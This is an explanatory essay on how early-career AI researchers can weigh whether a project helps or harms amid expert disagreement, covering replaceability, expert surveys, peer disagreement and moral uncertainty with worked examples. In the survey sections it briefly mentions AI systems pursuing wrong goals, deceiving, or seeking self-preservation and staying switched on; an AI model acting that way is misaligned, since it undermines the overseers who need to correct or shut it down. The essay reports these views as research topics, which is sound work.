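# How early-career AI researchers can judge whether a project helps or harms when experts disagree

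## What it means for a research project to help or harm

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) changes what computer systems can do, how reliably they do it, and who is harmed when they fail. Many people who enter the field choose a topic partly because they want their work to do good, but experienced researchers disagree about whether whole areas of AI research help or harm. The best-known case is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Some specialists think it lowers the risk of catastrophe, and others think it brings dangerous systems sooner.

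These people disagree about the *sign* of a project. The sign is positive if the world is better with the project than it would have been without it, and negative if the world is worse. It doesn't indicate how large the effect is.

### Compared with what

The definition compares what happens when a researcher does a project with the project's *counterfactual*, which nobody observes. The counterfactual is what would have happened if this researcher had not done the project, including who else would have done it. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, uses the same standard. Its example is a first-year medical student who comes across an injured pedestrian and starts first aid. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and doesn't call, so the pedestrian gets help from a novice instead of an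 experienced doctor. The student's overall effect is negative, even though the first aid helps, because the pedestrian would have received better care if the student had not stepped in.

A research project can make things worse in ways that don't appear in the finished paper, even if the result is sound and has many citations. A student who announces a project may put off a better-equipped group that was about to start on it, which 80,000 Hours calls crowding out. A project also uses money, staff and attention that might have gone to something better.

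*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work anyway. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the standard calculation using the example of Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, a slightly less able applicant would have taken it and saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. If the other applicant would have saved eleven, the difference she makes would be minus one, even though she would still be saving ten people a week herself.

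The subtraction is incomplete because it ignores the work the other applicant would do elsewhere. Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that replacements form a chain: one person takes the post, someone else fills the gap that person left, and so on. A full account adds up the changes at every step. A student who loses a place on an alignment project might build products at a company or start a better alignment project elsewhere.

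How much replaceability matters in practice is uncertain, and its early advocates overstated its importance. 80,000 Hours apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for having sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero. Employers often can't find a suitable second candidate, and then the work doesn't happen. The top candidate may also be much better than the next. Even if a replacement would have produced half of the direct effect, the remaining half of a large benefit or harm is still large.

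A project can have a sign close to zero and still be wrong to do on some moral views, because sign, as defined here, concerns only outcomes. This weakens the common excuse that someone else would do the same harm anyway. MacAskill had argued that an engineer who joins a petrochemical company harms nobody if the person hired instead would have caused the same carbon dioxide emissions. 80,000 Hours came to regret using this reasoning, known as replaceability, as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It noted that most moral theories outside consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter) reject the reasoning, since it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him.

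If one group doesn't do a research project, another group will often do it later. If another group would have published the same method eight months later, the project makes the method available eight months earlier. That may be trivial, or it may determine whether the method is ready before a particular model comes out. A student can at least ask a prospective supervisor who else would do the work, and when.

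### Doing nothing and doing harm

The risk that a project will come to nothing is different from the risk that it will do damage, though people often confuse the two. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether anyone can be 60% confident that a well-defined AI safety project is beneficial, or whether the odds are nearer 51 to 49. Looking 20 to 50 years ahead, he put the odds at about 60/40 for work on alignment, on security and on understanding the insides of models. But he thought it overwhelmingly likely that any such piece of work would make no difference in the end, and his 60/40 estimate applied only to the cases where it did.

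Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, was more pessimistic. He put the odds of helping rather than harming at worse than 51/49 for people who hope to improve the very long-run future, though he conceded that 60/40 is more reasonable for smaller aims. He is still glad to work on AI safety.

The fear that a project will change nothing is separate from the fear that it will do harm. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a project has a 98% chance of changing nothing, a 1.2% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of harming. If it has any effect, the odds are Wiblin's 60/40 in favor of helping. Those odds could stay the same if the chance of changing nothing fell to 50%, even though the chance of having some effect would grow 25-fold.

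A project that probably does nothing may need a better question, more computing power or a more skilful researcher. If a project does more harm than good, these changes make it worse, because a stronger result does more damage. A project that is more likely to help than harm can still leave the world worse off on average. For example, if it has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing harm twice as large as the benefit, its expected effect is negative (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2).

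### Three kinds of disagreement

Two competent researchers can read the same proposal, agree on everything technical in it, and still disagree about how much good or harm it would do. They may differ about which harms matter, how dangerous AI systems will become, or what other people will do with the result.

**Moral disagreement** is about whose harms count, and how much. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) argues that AI safety has drawn its boundaries so that harms to some people count as catastrophe while harms to Black people count as mere bias. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the papers on AI ethics, the field that studies discrimination, privacy loss and similar harms. Of 2,182 safety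 papers, eight mentioned race. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because the classification assigned each paper to one field and listed discrimination under ethics. The counts would also be similar if researchers in the two fields shared the same values and had divided the work between them.

People still disagree about whether present harms or the risk of extinction matter more. Silva and Oduro cite the physicist Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that such issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct. Two people could agree on the probability of extinction and on how many job applicants faulty software rejects, and still rank the two problems differently.

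Part of this disagreement is factual, however. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a "distraction argument", which holds that concern with extinction draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that marginalised communities already suffer. The argument combines a moral claim about which harms should take priority with a factual claim, which could be checked, that the money would otherwise have gone to addressing present harms.

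**Factual disagreement** concerns how dangerous future systems will be, and how soon. Two groups with opposed forecasts jointly set out their differences in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. One group expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI systems automate AI research. The other expects gradual, year-on-year change, like that brought by earlier technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a later statement of the gradualist position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative but hold that its effects are limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They treat alignment as one defence among many and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

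A disagreement like this mostly changes how much a project can be expected to help. Someone who expects slow change, with time to notice and correct failures, has less reason to think that any one alignment method averts a disaster. They would judge the project harmful only if they also believed that the research causes damage that outweighs its smaller benefit.

**Strategic disagreement** concerns how companies, governments and other researchers will respond to a research result. In an invented example, a safety method lowers a new model's chance of causing a serious accident from 3% to 0.8%. A company in a close race would have released the model at 3%, so the method removes 2.2 percentage points of risk. A more cautious company, with a rule against releasing anything above 1%, would have held the model back but now releases it, so the method adds 0.8 points of risk. Leaving aside any good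 the model might do, the same method helps in the first case and harms in the second.

The AI researcher Critch believes the important pattern is the second, in which progress in alignment hastens the release of powerful systems and leaves society less time to agree on treaties. The racing company is a reasonable counterexample, and we need evidence to determine which type of company is more common.

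It is easy to mistake one kind of disagreement for another. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. On existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction), optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs. Yann LeCun, an optimist, expects personal AI assistants to screen out manipulative AI as spam filters screen email. Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. On AI companions, by contrast, one pair of guests did not contest the measured fall in loneliness but disagreed about whether comfort from an artificial partner is the good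 that matters.

The podcast guests were not a sample of AI researchers, and they were arguing about AI in general rather than particular projects. Speakers also left 42.5% of the value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that an opponent has different values. This matters because evidence can in principle narrow a factual or strategic disagreement, but people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whose harms should take priority.

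### What is particular to early-career researchers

Everyone in AI faces these disagreements, but beginners have less experience to draw on. A senior researcher can look back on twenty years of research choices, including bad ones. A second-year doctoral student may have finished only one project, and its acceptance at a conference is evidence of technical skill, not of judgement about consequences. 80,000 Hours lists poor strategic judgement as a common failing of novices, who may, for instance, publicise information without realising how sensitive it is. The charity also warns that accidental harm is more likely in fields that lack expert consensus or where people can't tell whether they are succeeding. Both are true of AI safety, so researchers there learn slowly from experience.

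Beginners also seldom choose from the full range of topics, because supervisors have grants for particular work and funders have priorities. Silva and Oduro suggest one way those priorities form: AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangers they will test for, the frameworks determine which tests get built, and the tests shape which research can win funding and publication. Most of these frameworks set no threshold for racial or other discriminatory harm. Silva and Oduro's account of how priorities form is an interpretation, and they do not measure funding decisions, but if it is right, the frameworks affect which funded places students can find.

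The people around a student are also likely to share a worldview. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The fields overlap more than that figure suggests, because about half of the researchers with two or more papers had matched keywords from both. The literature looks even more divided, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4% of 3,555 papers as not engaging with the tensions between the two fields. When a student's whole laboratory thinks a project is valuable, its members may therefore not have reached that view independently.

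How much difference a student makes by joining a project also depends on who chose the topic. If a supervisor already has the money for a project and three applicants want it, the work will probably go ahead even if one of them declines. A student who proposes an unusual topic is harder to replace, so their decision makes more difference, whether the project helps or harms.

Finally, a first project trains the researcher, and that training may matter for decades. Critch scored ten research areas separately for how much they help prevent extinction-scale AI risks and how much they teach someone who wants to think about those risks. The two scores often differ. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be a decision-maker, got 3 out of 10 for helpfulness and 8 for educational value, while work on holding AI systems and their makers accountable got 8 for helpfulness and 3 for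 educational value. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, but it is sensible for anyone early in their career to judge helpfulness and educational value separately.

How long skills keep their value is much less clear. MacAskill argued that new evidence and ethical arguments over 30 years should change anyone's view of which cause is most important. AI adds to the uncertainty. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference that future jobs will be radically different and demand a lot of adaptation, though he doubts that any single laboratory milestone will suddenly put researchers out of work.

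### The three-project example

An invented case puts these pieces together. A new doctoral student can take one of three projects:

- a better training method for aligning current AI models
- an audit of hiring software for discrimination
- a test of whether alignment results obtained on current models carry over to stronger ones

The student takes three worldviews seriously. A *worldview* is a set of moral and factual beliefs that together give each project a value. On View 1, catastrophe is the main harm and alignment research lowers the risk. On View 2, catastrophe is also the main harm, but alignment research brings it sooner. On View 3, present harms matter most. The student's *credence* in each view is how probable the student thinks it is, and the three credences add up to 1.

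| Project | View 1 (credence 0.40) | View 2 (credence 0.25) | View 3 (credence 0.35) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Better training method | 10 | −12 | 1 |
| Audit of hiring software | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Test of carry-over to stronger models | 6 | 2 | 0 |

All the numbers, including the credences, are made up. Each value is a project's overall effect according to one view, after subtracting what other people would have done anyway. Zero means the project makes no difference. Putting all three views on one scale is a further, contestable assumption, because it implies that 8 points of reduced discrimination can be weighed against 10 points of reduced catastrophe.

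Only the training method helps on one view and harms on another. It is worth 10 on View 1 and −12 on View 2, so people who hold those views would want opposite things done with the proposal. The audit is positive on every view, so people would disagree only about how much good it does. The carry-over test is worth 6, 2 and 0 on Views 1, 2 and 3. Somebody who holds View 3 would call it a waste of a doctorate, but it does no harm on any of the views.

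Views 1 and 2 have the same moral priorities but differ on the effects of alignment research. Good evidence about whether companies release models sooner when a safety method improves should therefore shift the student's confidence from one view to the other. That evidence would do little to settle how much weight View 3 deserves.

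## What surveys show about expert disagreement, and how far to defer

The student in the three-project example had to make up a credence for each worldview. Surveys of experts seem a better source for these credences, and they give a fair picture of how worried experts are about AI. They are less useful for judging whether a project helps or harms, because their designers have mostly asked how dangerous AI is, and hardly ever whether a particular kind of research makes the danger worse.

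### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see how everyone else answered and why. This one had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance.

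The panel considered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

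The panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that governments and companies add no new precautions. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. With cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%. Individual experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

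They also differed over what to worry about. Each expert chose the three most concerning risks from the same full list. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 26.8% of the experts picked it, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5%, about half the share that the top risk received. Some of the disagreement comes from overlapping categories, since an expert who fears AI-designed weapons could choose either "weapons and cyberattacks" or "dangerous capabilities". Even so, a student who works on the most common concern would be working on one that about a quarter of the experts put in their top three.

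### How the rubric decides which harms count

To compare 24 risks on one scale, Saeri and colleagues used a rubric with ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy, and human and civil rights. One of the 24 risks was AI welfare, meaning harm to AI systems themselves, but none of the ten areas covered it, so the researchers told experts to adapt the area for human and civil rights. Experts found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the framing. Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of the main figures and cautioned against treating its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. The rubric also had no area for harm to animals.

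The results also depend on the thresholds, and the researchers acknowledge that small changes to them could move a risk across the 10% line. Treating a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion in losses values each death at $100,000, which many people would reject. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot tests because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

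Estimates are far lower when catastrophe is defined more strictly. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, how likely an AI-related catastrophe was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Those figures are compatible with the Delphi results, because an event can cost $100 billion without killing anyone. A student who quotes an expert estimate of catastrophe therefore needs to include the definition used.

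### What experts disagree about

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covers 2,778 people with papers at leading AI venues. The responses are from 2023. No later results appear to have been published, although AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentions a 2024 round.

Of these researchers, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

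Grace and colleagues also found broad agreement that research to minimise the risks of AI deserves higher priority. Someone who holds View 2 could agree with this without supporting alignment research, because on View 2 alignment research brings catastrophe sooner. The respondents were split on whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity, a question much closer to the dispute between Views 1 and 2.

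The wording of a question can also shift the answers by decades. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The corresponding date for the full automation of every occupation, which sounds like much the same event, was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such framing effects as a general weakness of expert surveys. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and worked one out on the spot.

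In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used a much smaller survey to look for the causes of disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while the other saw advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives of its own, including self-preservation.

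Respondents who were more familiar with safety research tended to be more concerned. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The more familiar respondents were with it, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature.

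The correlation only weakly supports that explanation. At −0.23, it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and the cause could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one ordinary news story about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the reading had any effect. However, the texts took only a few minutes to read, and someone who spent a month on the literature might respond differently.

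Experts who agree that catastrophic risks warrant concern may still think those risks are overstated. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The survey also found that 57% agreed that some present or future AI systems may have a welfare that people should care about. The Delphi rubric had no column for harm to that welfare.

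### How far debate moves people

If experts disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long and careful debate should reduce their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice. In 2022 it held a tournament for 169 specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments over four months, but that neither group materially changed the other's views.

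The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project that followed in spring 2023. Eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. At the start, the median concerned participant saw a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic saw a 0.10% chance. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the other side's arguments.

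Each group could summarise the other's case well, so ignorance of the other side poorly explains their disagreement. The groups also agreed on much of the future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and they gave similar odds of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

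Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups' views closer together. One of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

The organisers recruited the concerned participants through staff at the project's funder and the wider effective altruism community, and chose both groups because they disagreed strongly. People with less extreme views might change their minds more. But such stubbornness is common outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* collected the experiences of scholars who had worked with opponents on a joint study. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported no change, and 41% said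 it was complicated.

Events may narrow disagreement more than argument does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports how 264 people rated the importance of AI in 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. Most individuals' ratings hardly changed, though, with 74% staying within one point of their first answer. The question was also about AI's importance, and people who agree that a technology matters enormously can still disagree about whether it will kill them.

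So far, a good short-term forecasting record does not show whom to trust about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have since been resolved. Both superforecasters and specialists underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and specialists gave 8.6%. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with a person's views on long-term risk.

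### Whether to split the difference

Philosophers study a simpler version of the student's problem. Two people are *epistemic peers* on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. If they discover that they disagree, how much should each change their view?

On the *equal-weight view*, when two people who are equally able to judge a question disagree, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. David Christensen illustrates this in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) with two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has reason, apart from the disputed sum itself, to think the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident in their answers.

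In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga adds that someone who favoured their own answer in every such dispute could count each one as further evidence of being the better judge. After enough disputes over restaurant bills, they would conclude that they were better at arithmetic than their friend, without ever checking who was right. Elga reasonably finds this absurd.

On the *steadfast view*, a person may sometimes keep their opinion when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly defended it in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) by arguing that what people should believe depends on the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2, and one person reads it correctly while the other misreads it and arrives at 0.8. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, regardless of who reasoned better. Kelly later took a middle position, treating a peer's opinion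 as one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest.

For a student, the choice between the steadfast and equal-weight views can determine whether a project's expected value is positive or negative. Suppose the better training method is worth 10 if alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe and −12 if it brings catastrophe sooner. With View 3 set aside, the student's credences of 0.40 and 0.25 imply a probability of 0.615 that it lowers the risk. The expected value is then 0.615 × 10 − 0.385 × 12, or about 1.5. A friend whom the student regards as a peer puts that probability at 0.40. A steadfast student would stay at 0.615 and keep the project. A student who gave the friend's estimate equal weight would move to about 0.51 and drop the project, because its expected value would fall to about −0.8.

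Kelly's point is sound, but a beginner can rarely use it. Someone who has misread the evidence feels as sure as someone who has read it correctly, and a second-year student has had few chances to find out which they tend to do. On technical questions, the student should usually give an experienced researcher's judgment more weight than their own, though this is hard to apply because experienced researchers are on both sides.

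Disputes about AI also differ from the restaurant bill because the two sides disagree about many connected questions. Elga gives the example of two people who disagree about abortion and about a set of connected moral and factual questions. Once they set all of those aside, neither has much left with which to judge how reliable the other is, so they have no basis for calling each other peers. Field's two clusters look similar. A person who thinks of AI as a tool and a person who thinks of it as an agent disagree about self-preservation, off-switches and how soon to build advanced systems. The forecasters disagreed even about how far to trust an argument with many steps.

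Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot continue to disagree if they start from identical probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and conclusions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes doubts about applying this theorem to real disputes, chiefly because people don't start from identical probabilities. Sceptics who begin with the slow pace of history and concerned experts who begin with extinct mammals clearly have different starting probabilities, so the theorem gives little reason to expect them to agree.

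The student can also use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* cites work in philosophy which holds that simply averaging the opinions of peers or panels can overstate precision, and that a set of probabilities represents the situation better. In the example, the student would keep the range from 0.40 to 0.615, over which the training method is worth anything from −3.2 to 1.5. This describes the disagreement more accurately but leaves the student without a decision.

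A researcher has particular reason to give weight to doubters when several groups could each carry out a project alone. Suppose a project is harmful, ten groups could each do it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it helpful. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The group that acts tends to be the one that most overestimates the benefits, a problem known as the *unilateralist's curse*. A student who is keen on a project that several capable groups have considered and turned down should ask why they did so. Their decision is evidence that the project is harmful if they turned it down for that reason, but not if they merely lacked the computing power.

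### When counting heads misleads

If each expert's opinion gets equal weight, a hundred experts who reached their opinions separately should outweigh one. But if they all relied on the same few papers or the same influential colleague, most of their opinions add very little evidence.

A standard formula shows how correlated errors reduce the value of a large survey. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, and the experts are equally reliable, the average of *n* opinions is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, 272 opinions are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and so are 2,778. Past a certain point, making the survey larger adds almost nothing, and a student would learn more from one well-informed person outside the group.

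In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment from the survey of AI researchers. The researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. Few people would treat the models' replies as 241 separate judgements, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Human experts are more independent, but they are not fully independent either. In the 2023 debate, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

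Self-selection is a separate problem, and a larger sample doesn't fix it. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a public form on which people nominated themselves, and they warn that these volunteers may be more worried than other experts. In Field's survey, about nine in ten of the 1,090 people who received the email did not answer. Depending on what the nonrespondents think, the share of all recipients who believe technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks could in principle be anywhere from about 8% to 98%. The true figure is surely nowhere near either end, but the replies alone can't show that.

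Survey results also depend on who is asked, even when the wording is the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The polls were months apart, so timing may explain part of the difference. Still, a student who used either poll to judge what people in general think would be badly wrong about the other group.

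Counting how many experts hold each view is least useful when they disagree about values. In Saeri and colleagues' panel, disagreements about who is exposed to a risk were mostly about facts, but disagreements about who is responsible for it were often about how to assign blame, which is a question of values.

A survey's choice of questions can favour one set of values. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven says he regrets taking part in the survey of AI authors. He objects that it dwelt on human extinction without specifying how this would happen, and that such talk distracts from urgent present harms. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know what AI researchers think about extinction. Both can be right. Researchers' opinions are worth knowing, but if 70% of a panel cared more about extinction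 than about discrimination, that would mostly reflect whom the organisers had invited, and would give the student little reason to lower the weight on View 3.

### What a survey can settle about a project's sign

Some surveys ask about research itself. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 specialists rated areas from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security. They scored each from 1 to 5 on importance, meaning how likely it is to reduce harm significantly, and on how much progress $10 million could buy. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 experts helped identify the most important and most cost-effective priorities in AI security.

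Rankings like these can help a student choose between two areas that both do good, but they can't show that an area does harm, because the importance scale has no negative numbers. An expert who thinks a line of research is useless and one who thinks it is dangerous would both have to give it a 1. Suppose an expert who holds View 1 scores the better training method 5, and an expert who holds View 2 scores it 1. The average is 3, a middling result. With the values from the three-project example, the same experts would give it 10 and −12, and the average would be −1.

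The ratings may also be too favorable. O'Brien and colleagues encouraged people to rate only areas in which they had expertise. This is a sensible way to get informed answers, but people who have spent years on a topic usually believe in it. Those who left because they thought it harmful might no longer consider themselves experts.

Field came closer to measuring whether safety work helps or harms by asking whether it often slows important progress and wastes time. Only 17% agreed. But on View 2, alignment research is harmful because it *speeds up* the arrival of dangerous systems. Someone who believes that would probably disagree with Field's statement and so look like a supporter of safety research.

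A survey would be more useful if it covered the factual claims that determine whether a project helps or harms. For the training method, organisers could ask how often a company releases a model earlier because a safety method has improved. They could name specific companies and dates so that people could eventually check who was right. Pooled opinion has a decent record on such questions. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, though it did not beat a simple projection of existing trends.

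The answers should also come with a description of the evidence behind them. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against it. This distinguishes a panel that says "50%" because it has good evidence on both sides from one that says "50%" because it has no idea. In the second case, a student could do valuable work by producing some evidence.

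Even a perfect survey of that kind would not show whether a particular project would happen without the researcher. A panel can estimate how companies usually respond to better safety methods, but only people close to the project know who else would do it, and when.

The answers matter more for some projects than for others. On Views 1 and 2 together, the training method has a positive expected value only if the probability that alignment research lowers the risk is above about 0.55. The student's estimate is 0.615, so one good survey could bring it below that threshold and make the expected value negative. The hiring audit has a positive value on all three views, so its expected value would stay positive whatever a survey found about which view is correct.

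## Theory: choosing when unsure which harms matter

Whatever the surveys find, the student is still unsure how much discrimination today matters compared with catastrophe later. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*. A person can know every relevant fact and still not know what they ought to do. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) sets out the main rules for acting in that state. It uses *choiceworthiness* to mean the strength of the reasons a moral view gives for an option. The values in the three-project example are choiceworthiness scores.

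### Following the likeliest view

Under *My Favourite Theory*, a person chooses the option that scores highest on the moral view in which they have the most credence, and ignores the other views. The student gives View 1 a credence of 0.40, the highest of the three. The training method scores 10 on View 1, so the student chooses it.

The rule's best feature is that researchers can use it without deciding how many job rejections would be as bad as a given risk of catastrophe. Many philosophers doubt that such comparisons are meaningful.

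A student who follows My Favourite Theory, however, ignores how much is at stake on the other views, including the 12 points of damage that the training method does on View 2. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who is deciding how to use a medicine and is evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare matters. Each of two options is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both. It seems like the sensible choice, but a follower of My Favourite Theory could never choose it.

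The rule also depends on how a person counts theories. Suppose Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism, on which people should maximise total welfare, and 40% in a view that forbids killing one person to save ten. Her favourite theory permits the killing. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and gives each 30%. The other view is now her favourite, so under the rule she must not kill, even though both versions of utilitarianism permit it.

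### Taking the factual doubt out

The three-project example has the same fault. Views 1 and 2 share their moral priorities, so they are really one moral view, with a combined credence of 0.65 and a factual doubt inside it about whether alignment research helps. Averaging over that doubt needs no moral exchange rate, because both values measure the same kind of harm. The student already has a probability of 0.615 that alignment research lowers the risk, and applying it to all three projects gives these values:

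| Project | Catastrophe view (credence 0.65) | Present-harm view (credence 0.35) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Better training method | 1.54 | 1 |
| Audit of hiring software | 1 | 8 |
| Test of carry-over to stronger models | 4.46 | 0 |

A student who follows My Favourite Theory now picks the carry-over test, without having changed their mind about anything.

Defenders of the rule need a principled way to count theories. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed treating two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of Tracy, who is 98% sure that benefits to worse-off people deserve extra weight but unsure how much. She gives 1% credence to each of 98 versions of this view and 2% to utilitarianism, so under this proposal utilitarianism is her favourite theory. She would have to act on it even when all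 98 versions agree that the act is wrong.

Gustafsson later suggested grouping theories whose values are comparable and averaging within the most credible group, as the table above does for Views 1 and 2. This is the most sensible form of the rule, but it still gives the present-harm view no influence, however much is at stake according to that view.

### Averaging over moral views

The leading alternative is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. For an option A and moral views T₁ to Tₙ, the formula is

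EC(A) = P(T₁) × CW₁(A) + … + P(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

where P is the credence in a view and CW is the option's score on it. The training method gets 0.65 × 1.54 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.35, the audit gets 3.45 and the carry-over test gets 2.90, so the student does the audit. The three original worldviews give exactly the same totals, because regrouping the terms of a weighted average doesn't change it. Nobody who uses this rule has to decide what counts as one theory.

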